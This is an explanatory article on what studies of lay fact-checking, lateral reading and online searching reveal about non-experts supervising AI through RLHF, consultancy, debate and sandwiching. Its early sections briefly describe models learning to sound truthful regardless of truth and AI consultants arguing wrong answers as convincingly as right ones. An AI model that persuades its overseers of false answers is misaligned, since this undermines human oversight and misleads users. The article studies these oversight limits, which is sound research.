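# What Studies of Lay Fact-Checking Reveal About the Limits of Non-Expert Oversight of AI

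## Non-expert oversight and how verification is measured

Non-expert oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people with less knowledge of the subject than the system has. A contractor does this when rating a chatbot's answer about tax law, and so does a user when deciding whether to act on that answer. Many of these people are laypeople, meaning that they have no training in fact-checking and no special knowledge of the subject. Developers use such judgments to train and evaluate AI systems, so it matters how often people can tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well. Researchers have measured a similar ability for years by asking ordinary people to judge news stories, websites and other public claims.

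### Training on human judgments

Much of what people want from an AI system is hard to write down as a rule. Nobody has a formula for good advice about a quarrel with a friend, but most people can say which of two pieces of advice they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a training signal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origin to such hard-to-specify problems.

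Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI applied RLHF to its language model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and worked in three steps:

1. The labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings.
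3. The language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference r_A − r_B is the predicted log odds that a labeler would prefer answer A to answer B, so the predicted probability is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that labelers notice it and care about it.

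The labelers' preferences were also the main measure of success. 85% of the time, they preferred the largest trained model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3. Truthfulness also improved. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the trained models invented information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Labelers can check a summary against the supplied text, but many questions come with no such text.

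RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and preference training mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The people doing this work have also changed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes corporate professionals, writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, though people with advanced degrees are still laypeople on most subjects.

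Frontier AI has broadly surpassed the documented scores of human experts on bounded tasks with clear criteria, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), although people keep an advantage in some areas, such as reliability over long tasks. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), crowd evaluation is limited by domain knowledge, since non-specialists can label simple images but cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

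### Scalable oversight, consultancy and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges reliably supervise more capable AI systems. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask that the supervision, whether labels, reward signals or critiques, stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises research on four oversight games, in which every method tested succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

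Consultancy is a test setting in which one AI argues to a judge for an answer that the experimenter assigns at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert also judges a single expert who may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

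In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it has chosen. This is closer to everyday use, since a chatbot normally defends its own conclusions and is often right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with weaker language models as judges. The consultant was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so a training signal from such a judge could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

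In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the other's false claims and so make honesty the winning strategy. This assumes that lying to the judge is harder than refuting a lie, which depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

Testing any of these methods requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, proposed by Cotra in 2021, in which the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts, who take part only at the end to grade the result. Their trial used existing answer keys instead of experts. Who counts as a non-expert depends on the model and the task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two tasks but excluded one from each analysis, because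 that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on exam questions) and also beat the model.

Fact-checking is a useful stand-in for judging AI output because researchers can verify the claims and score every judgment. The judges also lack expertise in the subject, as people often do when they read an AI's answer.

### Scoring a judge

To score lay judgments, researchers need a reference label for each claim, meaning the verdict that counts as correct, usually from professionals or experts. These labels are uncertain, since even professional fact-checkers disagree on some claims. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a judge who is right about every claim scores 95%, and a judge who shares the labelers' mistakes scores higher. Expert grading of AI is also uncertain. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people evaluate AI output on executive decision tasks, acknowledges that another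 batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the judge agrees with the reference label. It doesn't distinguish between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts as true, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that the judge rejects. Discernment is the acceptance rate for true claims minus the acceptance rate for false ones.

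Suppose an AI makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, and two people check them all.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| False claims accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Discernment | 15 points | 60 points |

Judge A is close to useless as a safeguard, because four in five of the false claims get through. Someone who accepted all 100 claims without reading them would also score 80%. The accuracy figures match only because true claims are so common in this set. With p as the share of claims that are true,

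accuracy = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance rate).

With equal numbers of true and false claims, Judge A's accuracy would fall to 57.5% and Judge B's would stay at 80%. In a balanced set, accuracy is 50% plus half the discernment. Accuracy figures from experiments with different mixes of true and false items are therefore not directly comparable, and a high score at checking an AI that is usually right may be very weak evidence of discernment.

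*EduPanel* (2026) reports both error rates for experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs, giving a false acceptance rate of 56% and a discernment of 34 points. If one output in twenty were wrong, experts with these error rates would be about 88% accurate, less than the 95% they would get by approving everything, though approving everything would catch no errors. Noticing a problem also did not necessarily lead the experts to change their own ratings. They revised only 21% of them where the AI's output contained a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was correct.

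Psychologists describe the difference between Judge A and Judge B with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from a general readiness to say "true". This matters for training programmes because a course that makes people suspicious of everything will raise their score on false claims without improving their ability to distinguish them from true ones. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds another component, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views.

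### How well unaided individuals do

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides the broadest baseline for people working alone. It pools 303 effect sizes from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, though 34% were in the United States and 54% in Europe. Participants rated the accuracy of real-world news items, usually headlines, and the false items nearly always came from fact-checking sites. Pfänder and Altay used only neutral control conditions, so the results describe people who had not been trained or warned.

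Because the studies used different rating scales, the meta-analysis expresses discernment as Cohen's d, which is the mean rating of true news minus the mean rating of false news, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The average was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), which is large. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a true item would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one about 79% of the time. Of the 303 estimates, 298 were above zero. Raw data were available for 42,074 participants, and 79.92% of them rated true news as more accurate than false news on average. Some of the others probably failed to do so by chance, since a typical participant saw only about 20 items.

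Pfänder and Altay found that people lean slightly towards doubting news. They measured how far people's ratings of true and false news were from the ideal, then subtracted the error for false news from the error for true news. The resulting "skepticism bias" was d = 0.32 (0.24 to 0.39), meaning that people were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. People doubted news that went against their political side much more than news that favoured it (a difference of 0.78), but there was no detectable difference in how well they told true from false.

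Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Overall accuracy was 67.87%, with 68.51% on true headlines and 67.24% on false ones. Unaided people in these experiments therefore accepted about one false headline in three. Discernment, the difference between the percentages of true and false headlines they accepted, was about 36 points.

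Those percentages show no overall lean in either direction, which is hard to reconcile with the skepticism bias. The response format may explain part of the difference. Sultan and colleagues analysed true-or-false answers, and Pfänder and Altay found less skepticism in studies with two answer options than in studies with a four-point scale, and more when a headline came with a picture. The evidence that people can tell true news from false looks solid, but the direction of their mistakes seems to depend a lot on how the experimenter asks.

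Measured discernment, the gap between acceptance of true and false news, also depends on which stories the experimenter picks. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, estimate that people typically accept about 60% of true news and 30% of false news, but warn that researchers hand-picked most of the items, some of them quite old. They cite an exception by Godel and colleagues, who used an algorithm to select popular stories from low-quality sources and had people rate them within 72 hours of publication. Participants accepted 57% of the true stories and 37% of the false ones, a gap of 20 points rather than about 30.

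Pfänder and Altay report a similar pattern in three American papers, with 10,170 participants, that collected headlines automatically and had people rate them soon after they appeared. Discernment was lower than the meta-analysis average, and the overall bias was reversed, with people believing false news more than they doubted true news. They also cannot rule out that some of the discernment in the other studies comes from fact-checkers' past work, since participants may have heard that a well-known false story was false. The results for fresh headlines are the better guide to oversight of AI, because a person reading a newly generated answer has seldom heard from anyone else whether it is correct.

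## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites

Participants in headline experiments usually judge a news item by the headline alone, but someone reading a website can also leave the page to find out who is behind it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 45 people evaluating live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford University.

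Wineburg and McGrew had reason to expect good results from all three groups. The historians taught at four-year colleges and universities, and historians routinely ask who wrote a document and why. The fact-checkers worked for well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations. The students attended a university that rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016. But the historians and students had no training in fact-checking, and they were laypeople on the subjects of the tasks, which were school bullying, wage policy and a lawsuit over teachers' jobs.

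Each session lasted about 45 minutes. Participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. Before every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open new tabs and do whatever they normally would.

### The three tasks

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on any particular group of pupils, although studies show that LGBT pupils are more likely to be bullied than others. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and then said which was more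 reliable.

All ten fact-checkers chose the Academy. Half of the historians equivocated, and 60% of the students chose the College. Only three of the 25 students worked out how the two organisations' positions differed.

Another task used a minimumwage.com article arguing that Danish-style wages would bring the United States higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, and describes the institute's research as nonpartisan. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both organisations, but neither one's website discloses this. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Those who had not reached the institute's website by then got a hint that someone else was paying for minimumwage.com and three more minutes to find out who.

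The remaining task concerned *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit in which nine school students challenged the state's teacher tenure laws. Participants read a short news report, learned that the legal bill had exceeded a million dollars, and had five minutes to find out who paid it. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and founder of the organisation Students Matter. To get full marks, participants had to find Welch's name in a reputable source and confirm it in another.

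| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Conclusion about minimumwage.com before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to do so, among those who succeeded | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
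| Average time to identify Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Quality of the answer about the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact-checkers were the slowest to name Welch because they chose their sources more carefully, but they were faster and more accurate on the two website tasks.

Percentages from groups of ten are rough. If six historians in ten succeed, the true rate among similar historians could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The gaps between fact-checkers and historians on the College's site and on minimumwage.com are still unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003 in each case). For the lawsuit, Wineburg and McGrew report a significant difference only between fact-checkers and students.

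### What the fact-checkers did

The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar page early to look for information about it in other sources, a method Wineburg and McGrew named lateral reading. Most of the historians and students read vertically, moving up and down the page and judging the site by what they found there.

One fact-checker, "Checker A", spent six seconds on the minimum-wage article before opening the "About" page, where she found the name of the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read its description of itself as a non-profit research organisation, and remarked, "This is profoundly not helpful." After just over half a minute, she was searching for the institute's name. She passed over the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, which listed the institute among several front groups created by a public relations firm. She followed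 the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story and searched within it for the institute's name. In the story, a *New York Times* reporter described visiting the institute's address and seeing no sign of an office. Checker A went back to minimumwage.com a little over two minutes after she had started.

"Checker D" showed similar care with search results in the lawsuit task. She spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page, including the short extracts under each link, before clicking. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. She skipped the top three results, which all came from organisations connected to Students Matter. She opened three news reports and a Wikipedia article in separate tabs, found Welch's name in Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. A student found the name 16 seconds sooner, on a partisan site created by a teachers' union, and accepted it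 without comment.

The fact-checkers mainly wanted to know who was behind the information, and they didn't rely on the organisation's own account of itself. Checker C left the College's page after eight seconds to look the group up, and learned from Wikipedia that it was a socially conservative association. When he returned to the article, he recognised the advice that "no group should be singled out" as a reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

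This required knowledge of the web, but not of paediatrics or labour economics. The fact-checkers knew which publications lean left or right, and that companies use technical tricks to push their pages up the search rankings. When "Historian K" tried to investigate minimumwage.com, she searched for the site's name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation behind the site. She added the word "conservative", got another page of results from the same organisation, and went back to reading the site.

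### What misled the historians and students

The College's website looked like that of a medical organisation. It had an official-sounding name, a logo, a motto ("Best for Children") and an address ending in .org, which one student took as a sign of government funding. The article had an abstract, section headings and a doctor's name. Students also praised the layout and the lack of advertisements. Whoever runs a site controls all of these features, and anyone can register a .org address.

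The historians found references especially persuasive. Seven of the ten commented on them, and several said that citations to journals such as *Pediatrics* made them trust the article. Of the article's ten references, six were to refereed journals, two were to Yahoo News blogs, one was to an online dictionary and one was to a legal advocacy group. One historian, who never left the page, judged the article "pretty reliable" because it cited expert opinion.

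Scholarly habits sometimes hindered the historians. "Historian N" began the lawsuit task by looking for a primary source, as historians learn to do, and spent nearly three minutes on a court document that never mentions Welch. He then visited the Students Matter website and recognised the lead lawyer's name, but did not discover who had paid for the lawsuit. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers and left minimumwage.com after an average of 26 seconds, compared with just over two minutes for the other eight. Expertise in judging documents evidently did not carry over to the web for most of the historians.

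The scoring limits what we can conclude from these results about people's ability to judge truth. Wineburg and McGrew awarded points for identifying who ran a site or paid for a lawsuit, and nobody had to decide whether higher wages had raised Danish food prices. Knowing that an industry lobby published a figure is a good reason to check it elsewhere, but the figure may still be correct. The researchers also chose the sites, several of which were run by groups with something to hide, and they acknowledge that other sites might have produced different results.

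### Whether people can learn it

Several research teams have tried to teach students lateral reading. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 230 first-year students in a civics course at a large American public university with open admissions. Four instructors each taught at least one section with the lessons and one without, with 136 students in the taught group and 94 in the comparison group. The taught group had six class sessions on checking information and three online assignments.

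Before and after the lessons, students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. A response earned the full 4 points only if the student had searched outside the page and reached the correct conclusion. Both groups averaged about 1.2 points beforehand. Afterwards the taught group averaged 2.22 and the comparison group 1.15. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a full score were 36 times higher in the taught group, with a very wide confidence interval (7 to 185). The ratio is large partly because almost nobody in the comparison group got full marks. In the taught group, the share with full marks ranged from 14% on a problem about the source of a claim to 44% on a fake-news problem. In that group, 39% of students did not get full marks on any of the four problems.

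Students' accounts of their habits did not match their performance. Before the lessons, they reported using such strategies between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% got full marks on even one problem. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, found a similar gap among 2,278 middle and high school students, who expressed a preference for some of the strategies before instruction but rarely used them.

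People who consult other sources about a website can still misjudge it. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested 87 students in an online nutrition course before and after four one-hour modules of videos, exercises and demonstrations. The test included a website that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and received funding from fossil fuel companies. Before the modules, 3 students consulted another source about the site. Afterwards 67 did, and 20 still did not. But only 36 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 who had looked elsewhere either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

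Average scores in the nutrition course rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. The gain is still encouraging because the lessons used examples from nutrition while the test covered social and political topics, so students had to apply the method to new material. Wineburg, a co-author, told Education Week (2021) that lateral reading "isn't a cure-all" but can remove many of students' worst errors.

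*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial in high-school government classes across an urban district in the American Midwest. The trial compared 271 students whose teachers gave six lessons over three months with 228 students in regular classes. One of the lessons, included in the paper's supplementary material, uses the website of the Against Malaria Foundation. The site has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money, which might put a student off, but a search shows that the charity is well respected. The method should therefore help people accept good sources as well as reject bad ones.

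In *A 'Good News' Story*, an early report on the trial, Sawchuk (2020) writes that the researchers randomly assigned three of the district's six high schools to receive the lessons. Students in those schools gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, compared with just over half a point in the other schools, a difference of about two points, or 14% of the scale. There was also preliminary evidence that Black students and students who did not speak English at home improved less than their peers. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, adds that students who took the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the available points. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, with three schools in each group, one unusual school could affect the result a good deal, and the researchers were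 testing their own curriculum.

These tests tend to reward the strategy that the lessons teach. In Brodsky and colleagues' scoring, a student who distrusted a bad page for a sound reason but never left the page could get at most 2 points out of 4. Some of the measured improvement therefore comes from students showing the strategy they were taught, which makes discernment a stricter test.

### Larger trials and lasting effects

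*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of four ways to teach people to assess sources. The average effect was small to moderate, at 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied widely. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true effect would be expected to fall, ran from −0.33 to 1.17, so a particular course could plausibly do nothing or even some harm. Courses that let participants use the open internet did better.

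Older people can learn the method too. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* summarises a 2022 study by Moore and Hancock of a self-directed online course for Americans aged 60 and over. Among the 143 people who took the course, accuracy at telling true headlines from false rose from 64% to 85%, and the likelihood of doing research before answering rose from 4% to 71%. Accuracy in the comparison group of 238 people rose from 55% to 57%. The groups started nine points apart, so they may have differed in ways other than taking the course.

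Recent studies with stronger designs have found less impressive results. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both groups showed small improvements in discernment, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, and neither kind of training had a detectable advantage. Because the control group also improved, this does not show that the trained participants had forgotten what they learned, but the follow-up provides no evidence of a lasting benefit.

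In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) tested several kinds of lesson with 459 Swedish students in ordinary classrooms. A fact-checking workshop did not significantly improve students' ability to evaluate credible and misleading news. Three months later, the students did not report using digital verification tools more than before.

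By contrast, Wineburg (2025), in *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*, reports an 18% rise in scores among 3,488 students at Georgia State University after 150 minutes of online modules. The sample is large, but the figure comes from comparing the same students at the beginning and end of a semester, so the effect of the modules can't be separated from that of everything else they learned in that time. People can clearly learn to read laterally when they are tested on evaluating a page, but there is much less evidence that they still do it unprompted months later.

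### When nobody else has examined the claim

Lateral reading replaces the hard question of whether a claim is true with the easier one of what reliable sources say about whoever is making it. Fendt and colleagues describe it as judging a source mainly by third parties' assessments while mostly disregarding the content. It therefore works only if someone has already investigated the source. Checker A could expose the Employment Policies Institute in two minutes because a reporter had already gone looking for its office.

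The method is much less useful for judging a chatbot's answer. The reader already knows which company made the system and can look up how well it performs in general, but the same system produces both correct and incorrect answers. Its reputation can therefore help the reader decide whether to consult it, but not identify which answers are wrong.

If the answer cites sources, the reader can investigate them as a fact-checker would, by opening them, finding out who published them and checking that they support the claim. These checks matter because a list of respectable-looking references reassured most of the historians. If the answer cites nothing, the reader can search for each factual claim separately, as one of the German groups learned to do, although ordinary searching can also make a false story more believable. Teachers have begun to cover this, and Digital Inquiry Group's *new curriculum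 materials for the civics classroom* include a lesson on claims made by AI chatbots.

Neither approach helps much with a new answer, such as an interpretation of the reader's own employment contract or an analysis of unpublished data, because no journalist or encyclopedia has covered it. A second chatbot can give another opinion, but it may have learned the same mistake from similar training material. The reader therefore has to check the reasoning against the contract or the data, or find an expert who can. In a debate, a second AI system examines the claim, but the reader still has to decide which system to believe.

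## When searching online made false news more believable

Social media companies, charities and government agencies have run campaigns urging people to look up suspicious stories in a search engine. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with American participants between late 2019 and late 2021. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. The researchers had predicted this in the plan they registered for the first experiment.

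### Judging articles before anyone had checked them

The researchers tested people on new articles because most readers come across a false story soon after it is published. Each day they took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of news sites. Two groups were mainstream, one liberal and one conservative. The other three were low-quality, with one leaning liberal, one leaning conservative and one leaning neither way. Participants usually received the articles within two or three days of publication. They read each one on its original website and rated its central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

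Fact-checking organisations would not yet have covered most of these stories, so the researchers paid six professional fact-checkers from leading national media organisations $10 an article to rate them. They used the most common verdict as each article's label. The fact-checkers rated the articles during the same 24 hours as the participants, except in the last two experiments, when they worked a day ahead so that participants could see the professional verdicts immediately after finishing.

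Participants in the search condition were told to use keywords to find evidence about the claim from another source, and to rely on the best evidence they could find. If no source they trusted had covered the claim, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust".

### What searching did to belief

In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned people to judge articles either with encouragement to search online first or with no prompt to search. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. This was a relative increase of 19%, which implies that the rate rose from about 30% to about 36%.

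Study 2 tested whether searching could change a judgment people had already made. About 1,000 people rated a false article, searched for evidence, and rated it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called the article false switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". Overall, acceptance of false articles rose by 7.1 points. The study had no comparison group that rated an article twice without searching, so rating an article a second time may account for some of the change, but the randomised comparison in study 1 had found an effect of similar size.

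Study 3 repeated the procedure with new participants and the same articles at least three months after publication, which gave fact-checkers and reporters time to respond. The increase was still 6.6 points. In study 4, conducted in May and June 2020 using only articles about COVID-19, it was 6.7 points. The largest increase, 10.7 points, came in study 5, where participants had to search on Google to receive full payment.

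The researchers also measured the effect on true articles. The last column of the table gives the resulting change in discernment.

| Study | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomly assigned groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | Same people, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
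| 4 | Same people, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Assigned groups with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the increases for true articles in studies 2 and 4 are too small to distinguish from zero. In studies 1 and 5, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as belief in false ones, so people became more willing to call articles true but no worse at telling true from false. In the before-and-after studies, searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones. Much of the increase for true news came from accurate articles on low-quality sites, where searching raised acceptance by 8 to 23 points. Participants already accepted most true mainstream articles without searching, which left less room for improvement.

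A plausible reason for the general shift toward belief is that a search usually turns up somebody repeating the story, true or not. If a person checking a mostly accurate AI system shifted as participants did in study 1, their overall accuracy would rise, but they would also accept more of the system's errors.

Some of the labels were also debatable. Agreement among the fact-checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose label would have stayed the same if any one fact-checker had changed their mind. Searching still increased belief, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they analysed this way. The effect was strongest for the articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed most. Some participants may therefore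 have found reasonable support for claims that were misleading rather than plainly false.

### Data voids and pasted headlines

In 2019, Golebiewski and boyd described a possible mechanism called a data void, a search topic on which little reliable information exists, so unreliable pages fill the results. Low-quality publishers help create these voids by coining distinctive phrases and encouraging readers to search for them. They also copy one another's stories, which can make a single false claim appear to have several independent sources. Mainstream outlets often ignore these stories, and fact-checkers never check most false claims.

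To look for this mechanism, Study 5 had searchers install a browser extension that saved their top ten Google results. The researchers scored the news sites in those results using NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate sites' reliability from 0 to 100. A score below 60 counts as unreliable. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

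When at least a tenth of the links led to unreliable news sites, searchers believed the false article more often than people who had not searched. Searchers believed it about as often as non-searchers when all the news sites were highly reliable (scoring above 85).

One of the false articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable news sites write about famine but seldom call it engineered, so people who copied that word into their searches were more likely to get results from publishers that agreed with the article. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the queries that used "famine" alone.

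Copying the whole headline had a similar effect. About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. The results sometimes included the article itself, but the gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded it. Because so few people pasted headlines, though, about three quarters of the queries that returned an unreliable site were in people's own words.

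People with higher digital literacy, meaning familiarity with the internet and its tools, were less likely to paste an article's headline or web address into their search. An increase of one standard deviation in digital literacy was associated with a drop of 3.4 percentage points in the chance of doing so. There was weaker evidence that people saw more unreliable sites when an article matched their politics.

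The researchers randomized only the instruction to search, not the quality of the results, so they can't show that bad results caused the false beliefs. Someone who pastes a headline into a search engine without thinking may also be more inclined to believe it. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the tracking data as consistent with the data void explanation. An experiment that gave people different results for the same query would be a better test.

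Dropout also weakens study 5. After consenting, 62% of the search group left the study, compared with 20% of the control group, probably because the searchers' extension was awkward to use. The remaining groups were similar on measured characteristics but may have differed in patience or technical skill. Study 1 had a smaller imbalance (58% against 51%) and is better evidence that searching itself increases belief, although its effect on a seven-point truth scale was not statistically significant. A further experiment with different search instructions produced similar effects, so the wording about untrusted sources probably does not fully explain them.

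### When searching corrected a false belief

Other researchers have found the opposite effect. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) ran two randomised experiments in Japan on the prejudiced claim that Zainichi Koreans make up more than 20% of welfare recipients. Zainichi Koreans are long-term Korean residents whose families came to Japan under Japanese colonial rule. According to government figures, they make up about 1.7% of recipients.

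In the first experiment, one group spent up to ten minutes searching online to decide whether the welfare claim was "objectively true or false". The control group looked up an unrelated claim about internet shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of the people who had looked up the welfare claim believed it, compared with 37.9% of the control group. The improvement came from people with the coldest feelings towards South Korea, whose estimated rate of belief was 26% if they had looked up the claim and 50% if they had not.

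That result is surprising because confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs, should have led these people to websites that agreed with them. In the second experiment, with 2,189 participants, researchers even told one group to look for information that was as agreeable as possible. Belief was 14.7 points lower in that group than in the control group, compared with 10 points lower among people told to look for accurate information. Most participants named a neutral, factual website as the most informative one they had found.

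Participants who had looked up the claim also felt slightly colder towards Koreans afterwards, even though fewer of them believed it. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to hostile material participants came across while searching.

Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, studied about 106 people in Switzerland, most of them vaccinated. Each participant watched one of three misleading videos about COVID-19 vaccines and then searched the internet for as long as they liked, which averaged 17 minutes. Their credibility rating for the video's content fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. But no comparison group watched a video without searching afterwards, so some of the fall may have come from having time to think or from answering the same questions again.

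Eye-tracking recordings from the Swiss study show that only about 8% of the pages participants read contained completely false claims. Over 40% of the search queries that mentioned vaccination were negative, such as those about deaths or side effects, yet people mostly read neutral or favourable pages. Many also looked up the people who appeared in the videos, much as fact-checkers do when they read laterally.

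These studies probably differed from the American experiments mainly in what information was available online. The Japanese claim was a single statistic that an official survey could settle. The Swiss participants searched in November 2021, when fact-checking sites and health authorities had published a great deal about vaccines. The American participants looked up whichever dubious stories were popular that day. Wide coverage of a subject does not guarantee good results for a specific claim, since study 4 also concerned COVID-19. The passage of time does not guarantee them either, since people in study 3 searched months later and still became more likely to believe the articles.

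Instructions may matter as well. The Japanese participants had to spend at least five minutes searching, or on a separate task if they were in the control group, and most had to judge the objective truth of one short sentence. The American participants had to find evidence about the central claim of a full article, which could mix accurate details with a misleading conclusion. These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differed in so many ways, and the Japanese result rests on a single false claim. Searching seems to help correct a false belief when reliable sources have addressed that exact claim, but can be risky when they have not.

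### AI summaries on the results page

The American participants in these experiments saw a page of links, but Google now often places an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied this change using a browser extension that hid the summaries from randomly chosen users. Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. When one appeared, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. Many people therefore settle for the summary without opening any of its sources.

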